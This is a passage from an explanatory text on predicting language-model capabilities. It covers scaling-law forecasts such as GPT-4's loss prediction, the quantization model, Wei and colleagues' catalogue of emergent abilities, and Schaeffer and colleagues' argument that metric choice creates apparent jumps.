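OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI considered GPT-4 too expensive to tune by trial and error, so it needed training methods that behaved predictably as they scaled up. As a check, the developers predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training set. They fitted a power law with a floor, $L(C) = aC^b + c$, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started and used no partial results from it.

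OpenAI says the prediction matched "with high accuracy" but gives no error figure, only a plot in which GPT-4 lies on the fitted line. It also withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. Even so, this was a genuine forecast across four orders of magnitude of compute.

The accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss is some evidence against a generality threshold within that range. Past a threshold, the rate of gain should rise and stay higher, and if this had made GPT-4 much better at predicting code, its loss would have fallen below the forecast line. But an average over ordinary code could easily miss a change that matters only for rare, difficult problems. The forecast is also weak evidence about the other signs of a threshold. A single loss figure can't show whether abilities in unrelated fields arrived together or what changed inside the network,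 and predicting OpenAI's code was a weak test of transfer because the code was new text of a familiar kind.

OpenAI also forecast scores on HumanEval, a benchmark in which the model writes short Python functions. It used models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered the predictions before training finished. For a set of problems, the average of the negative logarithm of the pass rate shrinks as a power of compute:

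$$-\overline{\ln(\text{pass rate})} = \alpha C^{-k}$$

Suppose a small model typically solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, so the left side is 2.3. If $k$ were one third (an invented value), a thousand times more compute would divide the left side by ten, to 0.23, and the typical pass rate would be 79%. Someone who saw only the two pass rates would think the ability had jumped, though it followed a simple law throughout.

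OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reports very accurate predictions for the third-easiest group and nearly as good ones for the others. The main exception was that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method only works if every model in the fit solves each problem at least once in a large number of attempts. This excludes problems where an ability might appear from nothing. The HumanEval results therefore show that abilities already faintly present in small models grew predictably, but they don't show how abilities with no trace in small models behave.

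Extrapolation failed on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model judges whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and the outcome. The correct answer depends only on the odds. Among the smaller models, larger ones did worse, so a forecaster would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did well. OpenAI cites this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

The report contains no forecasts for the exam results that attracted the most attention. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 213. Because so many people score between the two, this moved the model from about the 10th percentile of test takers to about the 90th. Other scores did not improve. The GRE writing score stayed the same, and the score on AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, fell from 36 to 30 out of 150. A leap in one general ability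 should produce more even gains, but comparing these two models is a poor test of this because they may differ in many ways besides scale.

### How sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve

A smooth loss curve might consist of many abrupt gains. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from three assumptions. First, a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and it has either learned a given skill or not. Second, networks learn the most frequently used skills first. Third, the frequency of use follows a power law, so that the $k$-th most common skill helps with a share of tokens

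$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose each token depends on one skill, and that learning the skill cuts the loss on its tokens from $b$ to $a$. A network that has learned the first $n$ skills has a loss of $a$ on the tokens they cover and $b$ on the rest. The excess loss is therefore proportional to the share of tokens that need a skill it hasn't learned:

$$L_n - a = (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

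The loss follows a power law in the number of skills, $n$. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the model size $N$, so the loss also follows a power law in $N$ with the same exponent.

If $\alpha = 1$, the most common skill covers 61% of tokens and the tenth covers 0.6%. Once the network has learned ten skills, 5.8% of tokens still need an unlearned one, and after a hundred, 0.6% do. The network learns the 101st skill all at once, but that skill affects about 1 token in 17,000, so the average loss barely changes. Real language has a much longer tail, with $\alpha$ near 0.08, so doubling the number of learned skills removes only about 6% of the remaining loss.

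Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. They built 500 small tasks and made some much more common than others. In each task, a network had to tell whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Small networks learned each task abruptly, and different tasks at different scales, but the average loss still fell along a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure.

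The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which share the same training text and range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. Loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083 for the six smaller models, but the largest did not fit. On some individual tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, as the theory predicts. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that these tokens depend on several skills at once, but acknowledge that ordinary smooth learning might be a simpler explanation. They had only one run of each size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise between runs.

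They then looked for the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts confidently and grouped together those for which training would adjust the model's weights in similar ways, on the assumption that such tokens use the same internal machinery. Many groups made sense, including one of cases where the model continues a numerical sequence. The theory predicts that the sizes of the groups fall off with an exponent of about −1.08, and they measured −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with quite a few others.

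*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The model also underestimates the token exponent in the corrected Chinchilla formula. When each token is seen once, the model predicts that a parameter exponent of 0.348 goes with a token exponent of $0.348/1.348 = 0.258$, but the fitted value is 0.366. So the model probably gets something wrong about the order or speed of learning.

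The quantization model's most important assumption for the threshold debate is that skills are independent. Soares expects general reasoning to be a skill that makes many others possible, and Michaud and colleagues concede that skills may depend on one another in a hierarchy. If they do, learning one skill could make a whole group of others learnable. The current model favours the gradualists because it has many jumps with no common cause, but it assumes this independence, and the Pythia results do not test it. The model also implies that a network would learn a rare but dangerous skill late and all at once.

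### Predicting abilities from smaller models

Developers have had less success predicting what a model can do than predicting its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* found that linear trends from loss to task scores fit closely in only a minority of cases.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced part of the difficulty to multiple-choice scoring. Across five model families, they measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the right answer's probability only with those of the other options, and fell further when they scored answers as simply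 right or wrong.

The reason is that the probabilities of the wrong answers change too. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 4%, one wrong option 3%, and two others 0.5% each. It answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 8% and the first wrong option 9%, with the other two unchanged. It answers incorrectly, even though the probability of the right answer has doubled. The right answer's share of the probability given to the four options has also dropped, from 50% to 44%. A continuous score based on this share is therefore no more predictable than the probabilities of the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score, another continuous metric, did not restore the lost correlation either. They suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

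*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models with equal compute can perform differently on the same tasks if their pre-training text came from different mixtures of sources. When the text is held fixed, models with the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, training length or architecture, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). Loss is therefore a good index of general progress. But the relationship between loss and score varies widely between tasks, and a score can even fall as loss improves, so a developer can't predict a future model's score on a task from its loss unless someone has already measured the relationship to that level of loss.

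Hu and colleagues train a neural network to predict a model's later task scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Using individual losses keeps the information about rare tokens that averaging would lose. But the network still learns from the history of known tasks, so it is better suited to tracking abilities that have begun to improve than to anticipating new ones.

The hardest case is a task on which every existing model is at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a partial solution. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of one task. They noticed that a model too weak to do a task from a few examples in its prompt can often do it after fine-tuning, and that more fine-tuning examples let still weaker models succeed. They described each task's score as flat until the pre-training loss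 $L$ falls below some value $E$, then rising in a straight line:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

The value $E$ shifts with the number of fine-tuning examples $m$, roughly as $E(m) = k(\log m)^{a} + c$. This curve was fitted on weak models with various amounts of fine-tuning data, then extrapolated down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The extrapolation gives a forecast of the loss at which a model without fine-tuning will start to perform above chance.

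Snell and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the true value, and some used only models with a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to emerge. By the extrapolation above, a 10-billion-parameter model would need nearly nine times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1 nats, so an error of that size would be large, though many of the forecasts were much closer. Larger models already scored above chance on these benchmarks, so the researchers could check their forecasts. Their success suggests that some apparently sudden abilities have measurable precursors. The method would not help with an ability that nobody thought to test, and Soares expects those abilities to matter most.

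### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Most of what GPT-4 could do at release came from pre-training. On multiple-choice exam questions, the version without reinforcement learning did as well on average as the released model. This made pre-training loss a sensible thing to forecast. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, where the natural measure is the reward, usually the share of problems the model solves.

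*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) offers a scaling law for this stage:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting reward, $A$ is the ceiling, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain. $B$ controls how steeply the reward rises. A training run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely matched the predicted curve. The work also found that a training method that looks better in small experiments can turn out worse at large scale.

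Forecasts for reinforcement learning are reliable over a much shorter range than those for pre-training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most runs stop long before they approach the ceiling, so a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount of reward, fits about as well. Both laws predicted mathematics results very reliably up to twice the compute used for fitting. Results on coding and planning were more variable because the training is noisy. OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 covered a factor of 10,000 in compute.

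*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* measures reward on problems held out from training but drawn from the same distribution. A model could match its predicted curve exactly while its abilities in untrained fields improved much faster or not at all, so the curve is also of limited use for finding a threshold.

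## The 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities

Researchers could forecast the loss of a large model, but when they tested the same models on particular tasks, they kept finding abilities that nobody had forecast. Wei and colleagues collected these cases in 2022. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and compared its appearance at some critical scale to a phase transition in physics.

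The definition applies to one task at a time, so a long list of emergent abilities supports a generality threshold only if the abilities appear together. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models [Linkpost]*, a forum post by someone who had argued against a sudden threshold of general intelligence, still calls the catalogue strong evidence that language models often make surprising jumps, though not enough to resolve the debate.

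### Eight tasks

Wei and colleagues' main examples use few-shot prompting, which relies on in-context learning. The prompt contains a few solved examples and then a new question. They plotted results on eight tasks for five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The table shows the first model to beat chance on each task. Three of the rows are filled in from Wei's later list in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*.

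| Task | First model above chance | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | $2 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Converting text from the phonetic alphabet | GPT-3, 175 billion | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Unscrambling the letters of a word | LaMDA, 137 billion | $6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Answering questions in Persian | PaLM, 62 billion | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
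| TruthfulQA (answering questions truthfully) | Gopher, 280 billion | $5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Mapping concepts such as compass directions onto a grid of text | GPT-3, 175 billion | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| MMLU | GPT-3, 175 billion | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Word in Context (judging what a word means in a sentence) | PaLM, 540 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

LaMDA needed about $10^{23}$ FLOP to do the arithmetic, five times as much as GPT-3. Even within GPT-3, the scale at which the ability appears depends on what counts as having it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives scores for three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues place the ability at the 13-billion model, because 8% is clearly above chance. Requiring usable accuracy would place it at the 175-billion model,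 which took nearly fourteen times as much compute.

On MMLU, models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP or less did no better on average than guessing, while those trained with 3 to $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP did much better. Wei and colleagues thought this might mean that answering knowledge questions across many subjects requires a model of that scale, unless the model can look things up. The jump was largest in the humanities and social sciences and smallest in science and mathematics.

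Word in Context is the best example for people who worry about abilities that can't be predicted from small models. GPT-3 and Chinchilla failed it even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected its architecture and suggested training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. PaLM had no such change, but its score jumped between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, so more scale was enough.

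### How BIG-bench scored a breakthrough

Four of the eight tasks come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Its organisers devised two scores to separate steady improvement from sudden improvement, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates the formulas. List a family's scores from the smallest model to the largest, and let $d_i$ be the change from one model to the next. Let $I$ be the gap between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the worst came from a larger model than the best. Then

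$$\text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(d_i^2)}}, \qquad \text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{median}(d_i^2)}}$$

A single large jump raises the mean of the squared changes but hardly affects their median. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The changes between successive models are 5, 10 and 70 points, so breakthroughness is 85/10 = 8.5, while linearity is about 2.1. If the scores had risen in equal steps from 5% to 90%, both measures would be 3.

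Breakthroughness does not account for how far apart the models are in scale. Suppose the developer in this example had also trained two models between the third and fourth, and they scored 40% and 65%. Breakthroughness would fall from 8.5 to 4.25, although the abilities of the original four models are unchanged. The measure is also sensitive to noise at the bottom of the curve. Scores of 5%, 6%, 5% and 90% give a value of 85, but 5%, 5.1%, 5% and 90% give 850. A high value indicates a steep rise after a flat stretch, but its size means little.

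Berti and colleagues report that modified arithmetic, spotting figures of speech and identifying chemical elements were among the tasks with high breakthroughness. They add that the leaps disappeared when BIG-bench's organisers gave partial credit. This anticipated the argument of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the choice of metric creates most emergence. Wei later disputed that claim.

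Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by eye, and two of them had to agree on every task they called emergent. They classed 67 tasks as emergent. Scores rose smoothly on another 58, and no model beat chance on 45. The remaining 40 fit none of these groups, in some cases because scores got worse with scale or did not depend on it.

The two methods do not always agree. The chemical elements task is a breakthrough by BIG-bench's formula, but Wei and colleagues classified it as smoothly improving. Closely related tasks also fell into different groups. Five versions of simple arithmetic improved smoothly, modified arithmetic was emergent, and multi-step arithmetic stayed at chance. Emergent tasks were not concentrated in the categories one might associate with general reasoning. The categories with the highest share of emergent tasks included analogies and social reasoning, but also word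 meanings and truthfulness. Logical and causal reasoning did not stand out, and mathematics had a fairly low share.

### Did the abilities arrive together?

Wei and colleagues also list emergent abilities from many studies, with the compute used to train the model that first showed each one. The 22 entries with a compute figure range from $8.9 \times 10^{19}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a factor of about 28,000. If one threshold had produced all these abilities, the figures should be much closer together.

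The lowest entry exaggerates the spread. It comes from a study in which researchers trained small LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition, which helped models with about 40 million parameters or more. The entry is a technique that begins to work at a certain scale, whereas most people would think of an emergent ability as a task that a model begins to do. Thirteen of the 22 entries are techniques. Without the addition study, the range is still a factor of about 190.

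Fifteen of the 22 entries, including truthfulness, long addition, exam questions and following instructions, lie between about $10^{23}$ and $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Developers happened to have trained models in this range, which could explain the cluster, although a supporter of a generality threshold could reasonably argue that language models crossed one there. The next table lists the models behind the fifteen entries and the compute of the next smaller model in each family.

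| Model | Entries in the cluster | Compute (FLOP) | Next smaller model (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 68 billion | 3 | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 5 |
| Anthropic's model, 52 billion | 1 | $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ | $6.1 \times 10^{22}$ | 4 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 2 | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ | 8 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 5 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 14 |
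| Gopher, 280 billion | 3 | $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 43 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 1 | $5.6 \times 10^{23}$ | $8.5 \times 10^{21}$ | 66 |

An ability first seen in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla could have emerged anywhere in a 66-fold range of compute, because no model in between was available to test. Ten of the fifteen entries come from the largest model in a family, the only one where a late-emerging ability could be recorded. The entries are also not independent, since six are variations on getting a model to reason step by step before it answers.

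A single real threshold at about $10^{23}$ FLOP would fall inside all six gaps, so it could explain the whole cluster. Fifteen separate thresholds scattered over nearly two orders of magnitude would explain it equally well. A threshold at $10^{23}$ FLOP would also not account for every ability, because GPT-3 could do some three-digit arithmetic by $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, while PaLM could not yet do Word in Context at $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. These two abilities therefore appeared at least twelvefold apart in compute.

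Comparing sizes within one family avoids some of these problems. Wei's longer list includes 42 BIG-bench tasks on which every earlier model was near chance and some version of PaLM was not. Three of these abilities appeared in the 8-billion-parameter model, 14 in the 62-billion model and 25 in the 540-billion model, with roughly an eightfold increase in compute at each step. The last 25 are a large and varied group, ranging from physics questions to English proverbs and logical fallacies. New abilities seem to have appeared in growing numbers rather than all at once, since 14 had already appeared at the previous step and 45 tasks were still at chance after the 540-billion model, although two steps are very little to judge by.

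The best evidence for shared timing comes from another family, Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, tested the finished models and copies of each saved during training on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. On six tasks that they had picked out as breakthroughs, average accuracy rose steeply once perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, fell below 8 (a loss of about 2.1 nats).

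Six tasks improved at one level of loss, as a threshold would predict. However, Xia and colleagues chose these tasks because they improve late and suddenly in the finished models, so some agreement in timing was inevitable. Averaging the tasks can also hide differences between them. When the researchers followed individual tasks through training, the scores fluctuated a lot but grew gradually overall, and they found no phase change in anything they examined. The jumps between finished models arose partly because there were only six sizes to compare.

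### Smaller models that passed the same tests

Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed. In their clearest case, the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, with 175 billion and 137 billion parameters, were near chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks, while a 62-billion-parameter PaLM was above chance. That PaLM was trained with slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. They also list three tasks that even the smallest PaLM could do, with 8 billion parameters and about an eighth of GPT-3's compute, so these abilities did not depend on size alone.

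PaLM's training text included more code and more languages, and its developers had changed it to read numbers as separate digits. Nobody has tested which difference mattered, since this would mean retraining large models many times. The 14 tasks include logic puzzles, reading comprehension from the GRE exam and Persian questions, which more multilingual text could plausibly help with. Another task is to name a film from a string of emojis. *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (Quanta Magazine, 2023) reports that the simplest models produced rambling text about "a man who is a man", medium ones guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex gave the correct answer, *Finding Nemo*. The medium models' wrong answer was already a film title, so the answers improved before the score did.

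New training methods further reduced the model size that instruction-following seemed to need. At first, training on tasks phrased as instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters and made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. Another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. In 2022 OpenAI used human feedback to train a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of the original threshold, and human raters preferred its answers to those of much larger models.

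The mix of training data can itself produce a real threshold for learning a particular body of facts. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Until the biographies reached a critical share of the data, the models learned essentially none of the facts in them, even after seeing each one thousands of times. The change at that share was sharp even when measured by loss. The critical point depended on model size as well as the mixture, so a developer who scaled up a model on a fixed mixture would see knowledge of those people appear suddenly, although adding more biographies could have produced it in a smaller model.

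Many of the tests in the catalogue soon became easy. In *1 Year of a Challenging Big-Bench Task*, Kim describes a task he contributed in 2021 that asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For example, "Tom Brady made a layup in the NBA Final" is implausible because Brady played American football. LaMDA needed 137 billion parameters to beat chance on BIG-bench's sports task, and Kim considered his task essentially solved a little over a year after he wrote it. In 2022, asking models to reason step by step on mathematical word problems helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters. Berti and colleagues report that the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.4% on GSM8K, a set of such problems.

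The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, was one of the tasks on which every model was at chance. Later models that reason at length before they answer, such as OpenAI's o3, did well on the first ARC-AGI test, which grew out of the corpus. Wei and colleagues had made a good prediction when they named such tasks as prime candidates for future emergence. But the newer models differ from PaLM in data and training as well as in size, so their success does not show that the earlier models failed because they were too small.

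### What the loss showed before the scores moved

Wei and colleagues checked whether small models were improving even where their scores stayed flat. They calculated the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks that were emergent for LaMDA. The loss would fall if the models were improving and stay flat if they were not.

The loss fell on all six tasks. On the three where the model writes out an answer, including the arithmetic, small models got almost everything wrong, but each larger model gave the correct answer a higher probability. The models were therefore improving steadily before their scores jumped. The loss also began to fall faster at about the scale where the scores rose sharply, so it still shows some sign of a sudden change.

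The other three tasks were multiple-choice, and the loss fell for wrong answers as well as right ones. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models make fewer extreme predictions, so fewer options get a probability close to zero. At some scale the losses for right and wrong answers diverged, and accuracy rose. Until then, the smaller models were getting better at recognising all the options as plausible text, but not at choosing the right one. One of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so some of its curve may be noise.

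Wei and colleagues also rescored three written tasks with metrics that give partial credit for overlapping words, and the jumps remained. This conflicts with what BIG-bench's organisers reported for smoother metrics, probably because the metrics differ in how much credit they give a nearly right answer. Wei and colleagues concluded that the loss can reveal improvement that the score hides, but does not explain why a score rises suddenly or predict when it will. For someone looking for a threshold, flat benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that models aren't improving.

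### From single tasks to whole domains

Many of the individual cases are well supported. A developer who had tested GPT-3 at 6 billion parameters would have had little reason to expect a larger version to score 80% on three-digit addition, and GPT-3's own developers misjudged how scaling would affect performance on Word in Context. Wei and colleagues suggest explanations that vary by task. A problem with many consecutive steps may need enough layers to carry them out, while questions about facts may need enough parameters to store them. Causes like these would produce jumps at different scales for different tasks, much as the catalogue shows.

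The length of the 2022 catalogue is weaker evidence of breadth than it seems. Of the 137 abilities on Wei's list, 118 come from BIG-bench and MMLU, and 51 of these are single subjects from the MMLU exam. Seven of the subjects first rose above chance in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and 44, ranging from virology to international law, in the 70-billion-parameter one. The 44 subjects share an exam format, and they may not have emerged together. The larger model used 66 times as much compute, so some subjects may have risen above chance just beyond the smaller model's scale and others just short of the larger's, though later work finds that MMLU scores tend to rise above chance at a particular loss.

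A much larger sample shows no common jump. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 openly available models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Scores changed continuously with model size on all twelve benchmarks, and sometimes fell. Mathematics and truthfulness scores varied separately from general reasoning scores and were at times negatively related to them, which is some evidence against one underlying ability. However, pooling so many models could hide jumps. If each family jumped at a slightly different size because of its data, the combined curve would still look smooth.

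Another result suggests that many of these abilities had a common cause. Lu and colleagues (2023), also described by Berti and colleagues, tested four model families on 22 tasks without any examples in the prompt. The models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks, which tested knowledge of Hinduism and the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the emergent abilities came from in-context learning. This may not hold for more recent models, which handle many such tasks without examples. But if the models in the catalogue got better at using examples, that alone could have raised their scores on many unrelated tests at once, without any improvement in the subjects tested.

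## GPT-3's arithmetic measured two ways

GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition is the standard example of an emergent ability. In their 2023 paper on whether emergence is a mirage, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers, and they expressed the argument as a testable formula.

### From a steady error rate to a sudden score

Suppose that a correct answer has $L$ tokens, and that the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. ($L$ is now the length of the answer and no longer the loss.) An exact match needs $L$ successes in a row:

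$$\text{accuracy} = p^L$$

The probability $p$ improves with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues let the loss on each token, $\ell$, fall as a power law in the number of parameters $N$. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad p = e^{-\ell(N)}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. The power law is only an illustration, and they do not require the loss to have this particular form. The table shows an answer of five tokens.

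| Chance that each token is right ($p$) | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 | Exact match ($p^5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 3.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

Over the first three steps down the table, mistakes per answer fall in a straight line, by one at each step, while exact match rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42. Counting only perfect answers would therefore make an ability seem to appear between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$.

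The formula also implies that halving the loss per token raises the exact-match score to its square root, whatever the length of the answer. With successive halvings, a model that is right once in a million attempts would improve to once in a thousand, then to 3%, 18% and 42%. If loss follows a power law, each halving requires increasing scale by the same factor. A developer who trained one model at each of these scales would therefore record two scores that look like zero, followed by a climb.

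Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. A mistake in one column can spoil the next through the carry. If the digits were always all right or all wrong together, exact match would equal $p$, which is 70% in the third row, instead of 17%. Real arithmetic probably lies between independence and this extreme, so the formula may predict too sharp a jump.

### Why a hundred questions can report zero

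On a 100-question test, the lowest score above zero is 1%. The model in the first row has a true accuracy of 0.24%, so 78% of the time it gets every question wrong. The researcher then plots a zero, as she would for a model that typed random digits. If each token is one digit, though, this model is right about 240 times as often as random typing. She would need about 1,200 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

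Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution, meaning the smallest difference a test can detect. It adds to the effect of the metric, because exact match pushes the scores of small models close to zero and a short test then records them as zero.

### Rescoring GPT-3

In March 2023 people outside OpenAI could query four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues showed each model two solved examples, then asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump at large model sizes.

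They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct the answer. Scores now improved smoothly with model size and worsened roughly in proportion to answer length. In a separate test, they kept exact match as the metric but generated more questions. Every model, including the smallest, scored above chance on both tasks, and exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as $p^L$ predicts.

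This is good evidence that the small models were not at zero, but weaker evidence that nothing sudden happened, because the curve has only four models. The two largest differ 26-fold in size, and the four do not include the 13-billion-parameter model, where Wei and colleagues first saw three-digit addition.

Berti and colleagues also point out that the curves for some answer lengths are irregular even under edit distance, and that Schaeffer and colleagues say their formula matches the data "qualitatively" without a statistical test. They object to the plot of the larger test, whose logarithmic vertical axis can make a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% between neighbouring models look gradual. A logarithmic axis is a fair way to show that small models score above zero, but the last step is still large for someone who wants correct sums.

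Edit distance is also an odd measure of arithmetic. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong, but it is off by 7,000. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, a 2023 article about the research from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, instead criticises exact match for treating an answer with one wrong digit as no better than one that is off by a billion. Both criticisms are fair, since neither metric measures how close a number is to the right one. But edit distance does track $p$, and the argument depends on that.

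### Two metrics behind most of the catalogue

The models behind many other reported jumps, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, were not publicly available, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if an emergent ability is a property of the model and the task, it should appear under any reasonable metric.

By BIG-bench's breakthroughness formula, at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible emergence. On Wei's hand-labelled list, 4 metrics did. Two of those, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed abilities. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise.

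The $p^L$ explanation does not apply to multiple-choice questions whose answer is a single token. Suppose a question has two options, and four successive models give the right one a probability of 40%, 48%, 52% and 60%. Their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their Brier scores, which for two options are the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option, are 0.36, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.16. If many questions in a test cross the halfway point at about the same scale, the average grade jumps too.

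Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-bench had published. On some tasks LaMDA seemed to gain an ability suddenly when scored by multiple-choice grade, but the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Berti and colleagues count three such tasks, leaving out one on Swahili proverbs that was not emergent under the first metric either. The direct rescoring therefore covers far fewer cases than a reader might infer from the 92% figure.

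The concentration of jumps under these two metrics is suspicious only to the extent that it exceeds the metrics' share of all BIG-bench results. If nine in ten results came from these metrics, nine in ten jumps would fall under them even if the metric made no difference. A better argument is that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways, and jumps rarely appear under the other metrics.

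The number of results counted as emergent also depends on the cutoff. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer's group called a result emergent only if its breakthroughness was above 100, and suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might reasonably qualify too. Their own four-model example scores 8.5, below both cutoffs. A lower cutoff would presumably admit more metrics, but also more noise.

Noise is still a problem because there are so many places to look for a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. They estimate around a million combinations, although these figures multiply to about 88,000. Even 88,000 combinations are enough for some to look emergent by luck.

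### Jumps made to order in image models

If a metric can create a jump, researchers should be able to produce one in any kind of model by choosing the right metric. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with image models because they knew of no reports of abilities appearing suddenly in them.

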